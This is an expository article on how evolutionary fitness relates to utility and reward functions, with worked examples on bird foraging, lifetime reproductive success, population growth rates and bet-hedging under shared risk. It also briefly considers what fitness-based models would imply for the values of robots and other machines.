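# Evolutionary fitness as a utility function, and whether it is a sound model for the values of machines

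## Fitness, utility and reward: three ideas that are easily confused

In evolutionary biology, fitness is the expected contribution of an organism, or of a heritable type of organism, to later generations. In economics and decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as maximising the function's expected value. The mathematics of the two ideas is similar enough that biologists and economists sometimes treat an animal or a person as if its utility function were its fitness, which they measure roughly by how long the individual lives and how many offspring it leaves.

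Some writers on robots have used the idea of fitness as a utility function to model what an artificial agent should value. This brings in two terms besides fitness and utility. A reward function is the signal that a learning algorithm uses to strengthen or weaken an agent's behaviour. A selection criterion is whatever determines which designs survive and multiply, whether or not any agent wants it. People often confuse these four ideas, and a statement that is true of one may be false of another.

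### Fitness: one bird and two feeding sites

Okasha (2011), in *Optimal Choice in the Face of Risk*, describes an animal with two ways of foraging. Suppose the animal is a bird. At a safe site, it finds 5 units of food in a given period. At a rich site, it finds 9 units if no predator appears and 1 unit if it has to flee from one, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The predator never catches the bird. Both sites yield 5 units on average, so average food gives no reason to prefer either.

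To compare the sites by fitness, a biologist must know what food does for reproduction. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bird raises 1 chick on 1 unit of food, 2.5 on average on 4 units, 3 on 5 units and 4 on 9 units. Extra food helps less and less, which Okasha calls a common assumption in foraging models. The safe site then gives 3 chicks, and the rich site gives ½ × 1 + ½ × 4 = 2.5. Counted in chicks, the safe site has the higher fitness, and that would remain true if every bird in the wood preferred the rich one. (Chicks are a stand-in here. Biologists also use measures that allow for early death, the timing of births and help to relatives.)

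The ranking can reverse when the bird's condition changes. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, consider a forager that needs a minimum amount of food to survive the night. A bird that needs 6 units by dusk will starve at the safe site but has an even chance of surviving at the rich site. The gamble therefore gives that bird higher fitness, although neither site has changed.

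### Utility as a summary of choices

The idea of utility is much older than any theory of evolution. Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022), in *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, trace it to Daniel Bernoulli, who wrote in 1738 that a gain of a thousand ducats means more to a pauper than to a rich man. Economists later disagreed about what utility was, and most now use a utility function only to summarize choices.

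The summary rests on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory. Wahde (2007), in *Utility and rational decision-making*, a set of lecture notes for roboticists, gives its four conditions. The agent can rank any two outcomes, or is indifferent between them, and keeps to its ranking. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C. If it strictly prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B for certain, and some other gamble between them is worse. And mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two options does not change which of the two it prefers. An agent that meets these conditions has a function u such that it always picks the option with the highest expected utility:

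U = p₁u(c₁) + p₂u(c₂) + … + pₙu(cₙ)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the possible consequences and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary.

An observer could work out such a function for the bird from its choices. The observer would set u(1 unit) at 0 and u(9 units) at 1, then offer the bird a choice between the rich site and a guaranteed amount, varying that amount until the bird chose each equally often. If this happens at 4 units, then u(4 units) = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, and 4 units is the "certainty equivalent" of the gamble. Repeating the procedure with other gambles gives the rest of the curve.

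The observer doesn't need a theory of what goes on in the bird. Wahde shows how little needs to go on inside an animal for a utility model to fit its behaviour, using *Stentor*, a single-celled animal with no nervous system that feeds by sweeping water into its mouth. When a noxious substance drifts past, it can turn away, reverse its cilia, contract, or let go of its rock and leave. In the model, each of these avoidance behaviours has a utility that rises with exposure to the substance and decays over time, while feeding has a constant utility. The model always picks the behaviour with the highest current utility, and it reproduces the animal's behaviour quite accurately.

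One of the four conditions matters for any agent whose utility is supposed to include its own survival. Suppose the three outcomes are winning 2 dollars, winning 1 dollar, and death. The condition implies that the agent would give up a certain dollar for a near-certain 2 dollars with some tiny risk of death. Wahde points out that people accept this kind of trade, absurd as it looks, every day when they drive to save time. A utility function in this sense can therefore give survival a very large weight but not an infinite one.

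### Utility as something felt

In its older meaning, utility is a real quantity in the agent, such as pleasure or relief, that causes the choice. The French economist Maurice Allais defended this view in the 1950s. Okasha retells a story by Bengt Hansson in which a professional gambler turns down a coin flip for three copies of a book or none, and takes one copy for certain. A utility theorist calls him risk-averse. The gambler protests that he loves risk but has no use for a second copy. To the orthodox theorist this protest makes no sense, because the utility curve only records that he refused the gamble. Allais would accept it as an explanation, because on his view how much a person values each outcome is separate from how he feels about risk.

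Some experimental evidence favours an inner quantity. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) cites a study in which people drew cards from four decks. Two decks gave small gains and occasional moderate losses, and paid off on average. The other two gave larger gains and occasional ruinous losses. Healthy players began to favour the good decks before they could say why, and by then their skin already showed a stress response to the bad ones. Players with damage to one region of the frontal lobes showed no such response, and kept choosing the bad decks even after they understood why those decks were worse.

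Birds also seem to store values. In experiments that Kacelnik and colleagues review, starlings learned that one signal led to food when they were hungry and another when they had already eaten. Offered both signals later, they preferred the one they had learned while hungry, even when the wait for food was the same for both and regardless of how hungry they were when choosing. The birds had apparently attached a value to each signal when they learned it. This is good evidence that a stored quantity guides choice, but weaker evidence for a feeling, which nobody measured in the starlings.

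The sentence "this agent has a utility function" can describe either the pattern of the agent's choices or how the agent works inside. The second reading can be literally true of a robot, because its program may contain a function that it evaluates before it acts.

### Reward functions and selection criteria

A simulated bird could instead learn by trial and error, from a reward function that the programmer chooses. If the function gives one point per unit of food, both sites average 5 points, and the rewards give no lasting basis for favouring either. If it gives one point per chick, the safe site averages 3 points and the other 2.5, so the learning algorithm will tend to reinforce going to the safe site. The reward acts on the agent while it learns, but the definition of reward does not settle whether the trained agent represents the reward or wants it.

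The pleasure of eating is a better match for the living bird's reward function than fitness is, because the pleasure arrives within the bird's lifetime and can change its habits, whereas the number of its grandchildren cannot. Robson mentions a proposal of this kind by Dan Cohen and Aviv Bergman, who suggest that the biological role of utility is to supply suitable reinforcement from consequences that bear on fitness.

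Selection changes which birds make up a population without teaching any individual bird. In the wild, the criterion is success in leaving descendants, and nobody sets it. A breeder who keeps only the birds with the longest tails makes tail length the criterion, but none of the birds needs to care about its tail. *The roots of rationality*, a study of adaptive decision-making, treats learning, market selection and genetic evolution as distinct mechanisms and shows how much their timescales differ. A chess master needs 10,000 to 50,000 hours of practice, while selection on the gene that lets adults digest milk took between 2,000 and 20,000 years.

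Robotics offers an example of a utility function that is distinct from a selection criterion. McFarland and Bösser (1993), in *Intelligent Behavior in Animals and Robots*, treated animals, people and robots alike as control systems that must manage several tasks. Their chief example was a household robot. According to the roboticist Benedict St Johnston's review of the book, *Tin men in pinnies* (Times Higher Education, 1995), the robot divides its time between recharging, dishes, floors and windows by using an internal value system to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each. McFarland and Bösser also likened the design of robots for a competitive market to evolution. The robot's utility function thus concerns its chores and battery charge, while the selection criterion is whether customers will buy it. St Johnston thought the comparison with evolution was unproductive, and complained that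 the combined goal function was already unwieldy with four activities.

Wahde addressed the same difficulty by evolving the utility function. His method uses an evolutionary algorithm, a program that repeatedly copies and varies the candidates that score best on a measure the engineer chooses. The candidates are formulas that turn sensor readings and internal variables, some modelled on hormone levels, into a utility for each behaviour. The finished robot uses the evolved formulas, not the engineer's score, to select the behaviour with the highest utility at the moment.

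### The "as if" claim

Suppose half of the wild birds inherit a habit of using the safe site and half a habit of using the rich one. Each bird breeds once, the young copy their parents' habit, and each bird's luck is independent of the others'. The safe-site birds multiply by 3 each generation and the rich-site birds by 2.5. After ten generations the safe-site birds outnumber the rich-site birds by about six to one (1.2 to the tenth power), and eventually almost all the birds use the safe site.

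An observer who infers the birds' utility function from their choices may find a curve that matches the chick counts. With the invented figures, 4 guaranteed units yield 2.5 chicks, the same as the rich site's average, so a bird shaped by long selection over such choices should be indifferent between them. The observer derived u(4) = 0.5 from this indifference. The "as if" claim is that surviving animals may choose as if fitness were their utility, because selection keeps the types that leave more descendants, even if the animals neither count their offspring nor want them.

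The claim has more content than the economist's use of utility because, as Kacelnik and colleagues explain, behavioural ecologists define fitness independently of what the animal prefers. They start from hypotheses about the environment, the available actions and the effect of each action on fitness, and predict that the animal will take the action that ranks highest in fitness. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* draws the consequence that choices should fit a scale of value that stays consistent across contexts. An animal can fail such tests, but Kacelnik and colleagues admit that researchers often explain a failure afterwards by assuming some mental process. This makes the claim harder to refute than it looks.

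Schulz (2014), in *Niche construction, adaptive preferences, and the differences between fitness and utility*, separates two claims that the analogy between fitness and utility tends to merge. The first is that fitness and utility often rank options in the same order. Schulz finds this plausible within limits. The main exception is cultural species like humans, who may come to prefer what is popular or entertaining even when it harms their fitness. The second claim is that the two quantities do the same job in their respective sciences, and he sees more serious problems with this one. Selection proceeds by small improvements and can get stuck on a local peak, whereas the economist's agent picks the best of all available options. Biologists and economists also judge similar strategies differently. Prairie dogs that dig tunnels to escape extreme temperatures make their surroundings suit their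 bodies, and biologists see nothing suspect in the resulting gain in fitness. A person who cannot get what she wants, and so comes to want what she has, also ends up better off by her own measure, but most economists and philosophers find this kind of gain dubious.

Houston and Rosenström caution that value in the evolutionary sense and utility in the economic sense may coincide but typically do not. In *From fitness to utility*, Sterelny treats the two as separate models of human action that are formally similar but rest on different quantities and causes.

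The economist Gary Becker was among the first to connect these ideas. In a 1976 article on altruism, he proposed that selection for genetic fitness may largely explain the preferences that economists take as given (summarised in Collins 2011, *Rotten kids and altruism*). McFarland (1977), in *Decision making in animals*, started from behaviour. Animals must decide when to feed, court and sleep so as to do as well as possible in survival and reproduction, and a theorist can calculate the best strategy and compare it with what they do. A textbook followed, McFarland and Houston's *Quantitative ethology* (1981). William Cooper went furthest, describing expected utilities in 1987 as "internal constructs that tend to track fitness" (quoted by Schulz). Cooper (2009), in *The Evolutionary Derivation of Inductive Logic (Part I)*, presents a theorem that organisms with evolutionarily stable choice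 strategies, those that no rival strategy can displace, obey the statistician Leonard Savage's postulates of rational choice.

### Four proposals for machines

"Fitness as a model for machine values" can mean at least four things, depending on whose fitness counts and whether fitness is the machine's goal, a filter on designs, or the historical source of a set of wants.

1. The machine maximises its own survival and copying. Its utility function counts how long it keeps running and how many copies of it come to exist.
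2. The machine's design is chosen by selection. Engineers, buyers or the bare fact of persistence determine which designs multiply, and the machine itself may have any goal or none.
3. The machine maximises human fitness. Its utility function counts the survival and descendants of people, and its own continuation matters only so far as it serves them.
4. The machine adopts the values that evolution gave humans. Its utility function contains the things that people came to want under natural selection, such as food, safety and the welfare of their children, instead of the number of descendants.

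A machine can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. A household robot that stays in production because it sells well fits proposal 2, even if its utility function covers only plates, floors, windows and the state of its battery.

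## Measuring fitness by offspring and lifespan

A machine built to maximise fitness, whether its own or people's, would need a way to calculate it. Biologists and writers on robots mostly describe fitness in words, as surviving and reproducing. This description doesn't specify how to combine lifespan and offspring into a single number, and the simplest ways of combining them rank animals in the wrong order.

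### The approximation in words

*Can a Robot Have Free Will?* (Farnsworth, 2017) describes a hypothetical machine that makes free choices. The machine models itself and its surroundings, predicts the result of each available response, and picks the one that best serves its "master function", the highest-level function of the whole system. Farnsworth says that for a living agent this function is "life-time reproductive success". He also gives single-celled organisms the goal of maximising their cell count "by survival and reproduction". In a multicellular animal the goal belongs to the whole body, since a line of cells that multiplied independently of the body would be a cancer.

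Farnsworth takes the term "master function" from two other biologists, but he cites nobody for either account of what the function is. He offers both accounts as descriptions of organisms, not as goals for robots. He thinks existing robots are still extensions of the people who build and program them.

A year later, Farnsworth (2018) generalized the claim in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified*. He identifies the inherited drive for fitness as the top-level goal of all organisms, and describes fitness as "lifetime reproduction success". He adds that the simplest organisms have no other goal of this kind.

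Lifetime reproductive success is the number of offspring an organism produces, so a long life contributes to it only through the births that the extra years allow. The common phrase "survival and reproduction" sounds more like two separate goods. *A computational model of affects* (2008), which concerns simulated agents, defines the utility of an event as the change it causes in evolutionary fitness, and equates fitness with "self-survival and reproduction". In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, an essay on the values of AI systems, Heylighen (2026) lists survival, growth and reproduction, but regards them as aspects of one process, in which a living system keeps producing its own parts.

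Van Hateren (2015) comes closest to an explicit measure in *How the Symbol Grounding of Living Organisms Can Be Realized*, a paper about giving artificial agents symbols that mean something to the agents themselves. He defines fitness as an expected rate of reproduction, in offspring per unit of time. The rate falls when food is scarce, recovers when food is plentiful, and drops to zero when the agent dies. The number of offspring an agent actually has is random, with an expected value equal to this rate added up over its life.

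None of these statements includes a formula with separate terms for lifespan and offspring. Van Hateren's version could not include one, because survival matters in it only because it keeps the rate above zero. Population biologists have a standard way of writing the same idea.

### Lifetime reproductive success

Let l(x) be the chance that a newborn survives to age x, and m(x) the average number of births to an individual that is alive at that age. Lifetime reproductive success is the sum, over all ages, of the two multiplied together:

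R₀ = l(1)m(1) + l(2)m(2) + l(3)m(3) + …

In species with two sexes, biologists usually count only females and their daughters. An R₀ of 1 then means that a newborn female will, on average, replace herself with one daughter.

Another invented example is a bird that breeds once a year. Half of the female chicks live to their first breeding season, a quarter to their second and an eighth to their third, after which they all die. A living female raises an average of 1 daughter in her first season and 2 in each of the next two. R₀ is then ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 2 = 1.25. Females that survive all three seasons raise an average of 5 daughters, but the average across all newly hatched females is only 1.25, because half die before breeding and another quarter breed only once.

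For an animal that can breed at any time, the sum becomes an integral:

R₀ = ∫ l(x) m(x) dx

Suppose the animal has offspring at a constant rate b from birth to death. Then b comes out of the integral, leaving R₀ = b × ∫ l(x) dx. Integrating the probability of being alive at each age gives the mean lifespan, L, so R₀ = b × L. This holds whether deaths fall mostly on the young or mostly on the old. Similarly, in robotics, a robot's longevity multiplied by its rate of doing tasks can serve as its score.

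By this formula, lifespan alone is enough to measure fitness only if every type of animal has the same fixed birth rate. Then only L can vary, and the type that lives longest has the most offspring. Robson discusses an economic model by Ronald Balvers and Arnab Acharya in which people maximise their expected lifetime, and notes that this would be appropriate if people produced offspring at a constant rate and the population weren't growing.

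### The growth rate

R₀ takes no account of when the births happen. In a growing population this matters, because a daughter born early can start having daughters of her own while a later breeder is still waiting. The growth rate, r, allows for timing. It is the solution of the Euler–Lotka equation, named after the mathematicians Leonhard Euler and Alfred Lotka:

1 = ∫ e^(−rx) l(x) m(x) dx

The terms l(x) and m(x) are the same as before, and the new term, e^(−rx), discounts each daughter according to her mother's age at the birth. If a type multiplies by e^r each year, a daughter born when her mother is x years old joins a population e^(rx) times as large as the one her mother was born into, so she makes up a smaller share of it by the same factor. The 1 on the left stands for the mother. So r is the growth rate at which a newborn female's expected daughters, discounted in this way, exactly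 replace her own share of the population.

For an animal with a breeding season, the integral becomes a sum again. The bird's three seasons contribute 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 daughters before discounting. Discounting at an r of about 0.127 reduces these to 0.44, 0.39 and 0.17, which add up to 1. The population therefore grows by about 13.5% a year once the proportion of birds at each age is stable.

The equation is easy to solve if the birth rate b and the death rate d are the same at every age. Then l(x) = e^(−dx), and the mean lifespan is 1/d. The integral is b/(r + d), and setting it equal to 1 gives r = b − d.

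Now compare two types of animal. Type A has 0.5 births a year and lives 4 years on average, so its death rate is 0.25. Type B has 0.2 births a year and lives 10 years on average, so its death rate is 0.1.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Births a year | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mean lifespan (years) | 4 | 10 |
| Lifetime reproductive success, R₀ | 2 | 2 |
| Growth rate, r | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Growth over ten years | about 12-fold | about 2.7-fold |
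| Lifetime offspring plus lifespan | 6 | 12 |
| Lifetime offspring times lifespan | 8 | 20 |

Both types leave 2 offspring in a lifetime, but type A does so faster. Its numbers double every 2.8 years, while type B's double every 6.9 years. If they start out in equal numbers and nothing limits their growth, type A outnumbers type B by about four and a half to one after ten years.

Early births can outweigh a large difference in R₀. Robson works with an animal that lives for exactly three periods and has m₁, m₂ and m₃ expected offspring in them. If λ is the factor by which the type multiplies each period, so that λ = e^r, the equation becomes

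1 = m₁/λ + m₂/λ² + m₃/λ³

A type with 2 offspring in the first period and none later has a λ of 2. A type with 6 offspring in the third period and none earlier has a λ of 1.82, the cube root of 6. By the time those 6 are born, the early breeder already has 8 great-grandchildren.

Robson uses the equation to find a quantity that an animal could maximise when it makes a choice. This quantity is the number of births discounted at λ*, the highest growth factor among the available types. The fastest-growing type's discounted births add up to exactly 1. A slower type's births add up to 1 only when discounted at its own smaller λ, so discounting them at the larger λ* brings the total below 1. For example, the late breeder's 6 offspring come to 6 ÷ 2³ = 0.75. An animal that always took the option with the largest discounted number of births would therefore make the same choice as the fastest-growing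 type.

This is a workable utility function that takes births as the outcomes and discounts later ones at a constant rate. It is less informative about what the animal should do with its food. Robson points out that the link between consumption and discounted offspring may not be simple unless the offspring expected at each moment depend only on what the animal consumes at that moment.

### Adding or multiplying lifespan and offspring

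Adding years of life to number of offspring, a literal reading of "survival and reproduction", can rank types in the wrong order. As the table shows, type A would score 6 and type B 12, although type A grows more than twice as fast. A sterile animal that lived for 20 years would score 20, higher than either type, although its R₀ is zero.

The sum also depends on the unit of time. Suppose one animal has 3 offspring and lives 4 years, and another has 2 offspring and lives 6 years. The longer-lived animal scores higher if we measure lifespan in years (8 to 7), but lower if we measure it in decades (2.6 to 3.4). The choice of unit sets how much a year of life counts relative to one offspring, and nothing in evolutionary theory determines that ratio.

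Survival and reproduction can legitimately be added when both are measured in individuals alive at the end of the same short period. Over that period, a type's numbers multiply by the chance that a member survives plus the average number of offspring it adds. If a bird has a 0.8 chance of living to next year and adds 0.3 daughters that are themselves ready to breed by then, its type multiplies by 1.1. Farnsworth's remark about single cells can fairly be read this way, since a surviving cell and a newly formed one each add one to the count. Over very short periods the same sum gives r = b − d. It is a mistake to replace the chance of survival in this sum with a number of years.

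Multiplying lifetime offspring by lifespan avoids some of these faults. The sterile animal scores zero, and changing the unit of time no longer changes the order. But lifetime offspring (R₀ = b × L) already includes lifespan, so the product, b × L², counts it twice. An animal that doubles its lifespan while breeding at the same rate doubles its expected offspring but quadruples its score. Type B outscores type A by 20 to 8 only because of this double counting.

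### Stable, growing and shrinking populations

No population grows forever, so most populations have an average growth rate, r, near zero over long periods. When r is zero, the discount e^(−rx) equals 1 at every age, and the Euler–Lotka equation reduces to R₀ = 1. Early and late births then count the same. In a population of constant size, a rare new type spreads if its R₀ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1, so R₀ is the right measure of fitness.

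The relevant R₀ is the one the new type would have in the crowded population, which depends on what crowding does. Suppose crowding kills half the newborns of each type. Types A and B both drop from an R₀ of 2 to an R₀ of 1, and neither displaces the other.

Suppose instead that crowding adds 0.25 to the yearly death rate at every age. Type A now lives 2 years on average and has an R₀ of 0.5 × 2 = 1, so its population holds steady. Type B's death rate rises to 0.35, its mean lifespan falls to under 3 years and its R₀ is 0.57, so its population shrinks. The two types had the same R₀ before the crowding began, so we could not have predicted this result from R₀ alone.

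r is the better guide in a population that is still expanding, such as one that has just reached an empty island, because it measures how fast each type multiplies while there is room. Robson similarly suggests that if a theorist ignores limits on resources, the quantity to maximise might be a type's exponential growth rate. If resources limit the size of the population, it might instead be the type's long-run numbers, and the theorist then has to consider how different species interact.

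A shrinking population reverses the advantage of early births because, as Robson explains, an offspring produced later makes up a larger fraction of the population. Suppose a bad spell cuts the births of types A and B by three-quarters, so that both have an R₀ of 0.5. Type A's growth rate becomes 0.125 − 0.25 = −0.125, and type B's becomes 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. After ten years, 29% of type A's original numbers remain, compared with 61% of type B's, so the long-lived type B is now fitter. If good and bad spells alternate, neither set of figures is enough on its own to determine which type is fitter.

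Population growth is only one influence on how an animal should weigh early rewards against late ones. In a model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, which Robson summarises, parents have a reason to be impatient even when the population is stable, because a child who might inherit their wealth carries only half their genes. The model implies a discount rate of about 2% a year.

### When breeding shortens life

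The comparison of types A and B took their birth and death rates as given, but in most animals the two are linked. Food that goes into eggs can't go into repairing the body, and a parent that makes many trips to feed its young meets more predators. An animal therefore can't maximize both its birth rate and its lifespan, and the best balance between them depends on how fitness is measured.

In a simple model, an animal that never breeds has a death rate of 0.1 a year, and breeding at rate b raises the death rate to 0.1 + 0.4b². Breeding a little therefore adds little to the death rate, but each further increase in b adds more. The best breeding rate is different for each measure of success.

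| Measure to maximise | Births a year | Mean lifespan (years) | R₀ | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan | 0 | 10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Lifetime offspring plus lifespan | 0.12 | 9.5 | 1.1 | 0.01 |
| Lifetime offspring times lifespan | 0.29 | 7.5 | 2.2 | 0.16 |
| R₀ | 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.30 |
| r | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 0.53 |

Maximising the sum of offspring and years lived produces an animal that hardly breeds. It lives almost as long as a sterile one and only just replaces itself. In ten years of unrestricted growth, its numbers rise by about 13%, while the type with the highest R₀ multiplies 20-fold and the type with the highest r about 190-fold. The sum therefore misjudges existing animals and, if used to design one, would also produce an animal that its competitors would soon outnumber.

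The difference between R₀ and r matters here too. With unlimited room, the type that breeds fast and dies at 1.4 years wins easily. If crowding kills 60% of newborns of every type, the 5-year type has an R₀ of 1 and persists, while the fast breeder has an R₀ of 0.69 and disappears. If crowding adds the same death rate at every age, the fast breeder wins again. So to predict how long an animal should live, a biologist must know what limits its population.

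### Number and quality of offspring

A parent also has to divide its effort among its young. Suppose one bird raises 6 underfed daughters, each with a 10% chance of surviving to breed, and another raises 3 well-fed daughters, each with a 40% chance. The first bird is twice as successful if we count chicks, but the second has more daughters that live to breed, on average 1.2 compared with 0.6.

R₀ handles this correctly if the parents' habits are heritable. Daughters in the well-fed line inherit the habit of raising few young and feeding them well, so every female in that line starts life well fed, and l(x) already includes her better chances of survival. The error comes from counting one mother's chicks as if they were all equal. For a choice that a mother makes once and does not pass on, a biologist has to weight each offspring by its expected number of descendants.

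Economists have met the same problem. Robson mentions a model by the biologist Alan Grafen in which parents spend their income on several types of offspring, which raises the question of how to define utility over those types. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) likewise bases the long-run success of programs that design their own successors on a lineage's ability to design successful descendants rather than on immediate fitness.

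### Life after the last birth

The value of l(x) at ages when m(x) is zero does not affect R₀ or r. If the bird in the earlier example lived seven more years without breeding, its R₀ would still be 1.25. The value of surviving from one age to the next depends on the births still to come. Doubling a chick's chance of reaching its first season would double R₀ to 2.5. Doubling a female's chance of getting from her second season to her third would raise R₀ only to 1.5, and preventing deaths after the third season would add nothing.

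*A computational model of affects* describes agents that maximise the utility they expect in future, on the ground that an agent which maximised its lifetime total would die once its expected future utility fell below zero. But both kinds of agent would make the same choices, because nothing an agent does next can change the utility it has already had. If utility is taken literally as a change in fitness, then, oddly, an animal that can have no more offspring and has nobody to help would be indifferent between living and dying, because it would gain nothing from food, safety or another year of life.

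Old animals don't behave like this, partly because many of them do have relatives to help. A mother that survives to feed her last brood raises its chance of reaching breeding age, so her survival should count towards her fitness even though she will lay no more eggs. The l(x) of a heritable type includes the effect of this care, because daughters of that type receive it too. Counting help to grandchildren, siblings and other kin requires inclusive fitness, which weights effects on relatives by relatedness.

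Birth rate and mean lifespan are enough to compare the fitness of animals that breed steadily throughout their lives in a stable population. Lifespan matters in this case because survival makes births possible, and multiplying it by birth rate gives R₀, the average number of offspring in a lifetime. In other cases a biologist also needs to know the timing of births, the prospects of the offspring, the growth of the population, and the effects of changing environments and of relatives on one another. A utility function with a separate term for years of life would contain a value that fitness does not. A designer may have good reasons to want a machine to last, but those reasons would have to come from outside evolutionary theory.

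## Risk, rivals and relatives: when counting one's own offspring misleads

An animal's expected number of offspring is an average over good and bad luck, and it counts only the animal's own young. When bad luck hits a whole population at once, the average is a poor guide to which type will spread. The count can also mislead when animals help their relatives to breed. Biologists have corrections for both problems, and each correction changes what an animal's utility function would have to contain.

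### Individual and shared risk

Suppose the birds in a wood breed once and die, and the young inherit their parents' habits. Birds of a safe type always leave 2 offspring. Birds of a risky type leave an average of either 1 or 3.5, with equal odds. Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, showed that selection treats such a gamble differently depending on whether each bird's luck is independent or they all share the same luck.

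Each bird's luck is independent of the others' if, say, a predator finds one nest and misses the next. In a large population, about half the risky birds then do well in every generation, so the risky type multiplies by ½ × 1 + ½ × 3.5 = 2.25 each time and overtakes the safe type.

Luck is shared if a harsh winter cuts every risky bird's output to 1 and a mild winter raises it to 3.5. Over one harsh and one mild winter, the risky type multiplies by 1 × 3.5 = 3.5, while the safe type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4. A steady type would need to multiply by √3.5, or about 1.87, to keep pace with the risky one. This number is the geometric mean of 1 and 3.5. For a shared gamble that yields x₁ offspring with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, it is

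G = x₁^p₁ × x₂^p₂ × …

The logarithm of G is the long-run growth rate per generation:

r = p₁ ln x₁ + p₂ ln x₂ + …

| | Safe type | Risky type, separate luck | Risky type, shared luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average offspring | 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Long-run growth factor | 2 | 2.25 | 1.87 |
| Descendants per founder after 20 generations | 1.05 million | 11 million | 276,000 (with ten mild winters) |

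The risky type's expected number of descendants stays higher than the safe type's even when luck is shared. After ten generations, the risky type averages 3,325 descendants per founder over all possible runs of weather, compared with 1,024 for the safe type. But runs with seven or more mild winters account for 84% of that average and happen only 17% of the time. In a run with five mild winters, the risky type has 525 descendants per founder. It is ahead of the safe type in 38% of runs after ten generations, 14% after a hundred, and fewer than one in a thousand after a thousand.

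Okasha gives two approximations by the biologist John Gillespie for the size of the penalty. When luck is separate, a type's fitness is its average output minus the variance divided by the population size. When luck is shared, it is the average minus half the variance. The second formula works best when output stays close to 1. For a type that leaves 0.9 or 1.1 offspring with equal odds, that formula gives 1 − 0.005 = 0.995, almost exactly the geometric mean. With separate luck in a population of 1,000, the penalty would be 0.00001. Separate luck therefore has little effect in a large population but can matter in a small one.

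Most real risks lie between these extremes. The general method is to average over the birds' separate luck within each kind of year, then take the geometric mean across the years. In the example with shared winters, suppose each bird of a third type independently gambles with probability one third. The type's average output is 2.5 after a mild winter and 1.67 after a harsh one, so its long-run growth factor is √(2.5 × 1.67) = 2.04. That is better than always playing safe or always gambling.

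Biologists call this bet-hedging. An individual bird would have more offspring on average if it always gambled (2.25 instead of 2.08), but randomising benefits the type because its members don't all meet the same fate.

### Expected utility and the two kinds of risk

A simple utility function fits each extreme case. If all risks are separate, an animal that maximises its expected number of offspring makes the choices that selection favours. If all risks are shared, Okasha notes, the utility function should be the logarithm of the number of offspring. The shared gamble then has an expected utility of ½ ln 1 + ½ ln 3.5 = 0.63, less than the safe habit's ln 2 = 0.69. Shared risk is therefore compatible with expected utility theory when it is the only kind of risk.

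The conflict arises when animals face both kinds of risk. Consider a choice between 2 offspring for certain and an equal chance of 1 or 3.5. Selection favours the gamble if each animal's luck is separate, and the certain 2 if luck is shared. If utility depends only on an animal's own offspring, the first choice requires ½u(1) + ½u(3.5) to be greater than u(2), and the second requires it to be less. No function u can satisfy both, because the individual's chances are the same in the two cases.

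An example that Okasha takes from Robson sharpens the conflict. In gamble A, everyone leaves 9 offspring or everyone leaves 1, with equal odds. In gamble B, each individual separately leaves 8.5 or 1, also with equal odds. An individual who cares only about its own offspring should prefer A, since the bad outcome is the same and the good one is better. But in the long run a type that takes A grows by a factor of 3 per generation and a type that takes B by 4.75, so selection favours B, the choice that looks irrational for the individual.

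Robatto and Szentes (2017), in *On the biological foundation of risk preferences*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their continuous-time model, shared variation in birth and death rates does no harm, although sudden disasters that kill part of the population need separate treatment. Robson and Samuelson (2019), in *Evolved Attitudes to Idiosyncratic and Aggregate Risk in Age-Structured Populations*, explain that the two results agree because they compare the gamble with different certain alternatives. The risky birds' shared luck gives them a growth rate of 0 in harsh years and 1.25 in mild ones. A type with a steady rate of 0.63, the average of the two, would do exactly as well. A type that multiplied by 2.25 every year, the average of the two growth factors, would do better. The safe type, with a rate of 0.69, does better than the risky one however the gamble is described.

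For shared variation in rates to be harmless, the life cycle must also be simple. In Robson and Samuelson's model, if females can't breed until a certain age, shared swings in the adult birth rate lower long-run growth even in continuous time. Rare swings raise long-run growth if they affect births to young mothers and lower it if they affect births to old mothers. Robson and Samuelson infer that selection would favour people who seek shared income risks when young and avoid them later. This would fit a tendency to move savings out of the stock market with age, which they consider empirically plausible.

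### Rivals and relative fitness

Investors who accept a lower average return for a smaller variance do so because they dislike risk. Genes don't dislike risk, so Orr (2007), in *Absolute Fitness, Relative Fitness, and Utility*, asks where risk aversion enters the mathematics of selection. He answers that selection changes each type's share of the population, which also depends on its rivals' offspring, and that each extra offspring raises this share by less than the one before. He says this is essentially the same as an earlier answer.

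If the safe and risky types start in equal numbers, the risky birds make up 33.3% of the next generation when they leave 1 offspring each, 52.9% when they leave 2.25, and 63.6% when they leave 3.5. The first 1.25 extra offspring add almost 20 percentage points, and the next 1.25 add fewer than 11, because the risky birds are increasingly competing with one another. When all the risky birds share the same luck, their expected share is the average of 33.3% and 63.6%, or 48.5%. Their share therefore falls from 50% on average, even though their expected number of offspring is higher than that of the safe birds.

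The returns diminish much less for a rare type. If risky birds start at 1% of the population, their expected share rises to about 1.12% after one generation, but they still decline in most long sequences of weather. The expected share after one generation therefore can't replace the geometric mean.

The economist Philip Curry used relative fitness to defend expected utility theory. As Okasha explains, Curry drew on work by Alan Grafen and John McNamara to propose that utility should depend on an individual's number of offspring relative to the population average. In a population of the birds that gamble a third of the time, the average after a harsh winter is 1.67 offspring, so a bird that played safe has 1.2 times the average and one that gambled has 0.6 times. After a mild winter the figures are 0.8 and 1.4. Both choices have an expected value of 1, so a bird with this utility function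 has no reason to depart from the population's habit. The same utility function leads other populations back to this best mix, because gambling would be worth 1.125 if no birds gambled, and playing safe would be worth 1.29 if they all did.

Robson and Curry don't contradict each other, because Robson defines an outcome as a number of offspring, while Curry defines it as that number relative to everyone else's.

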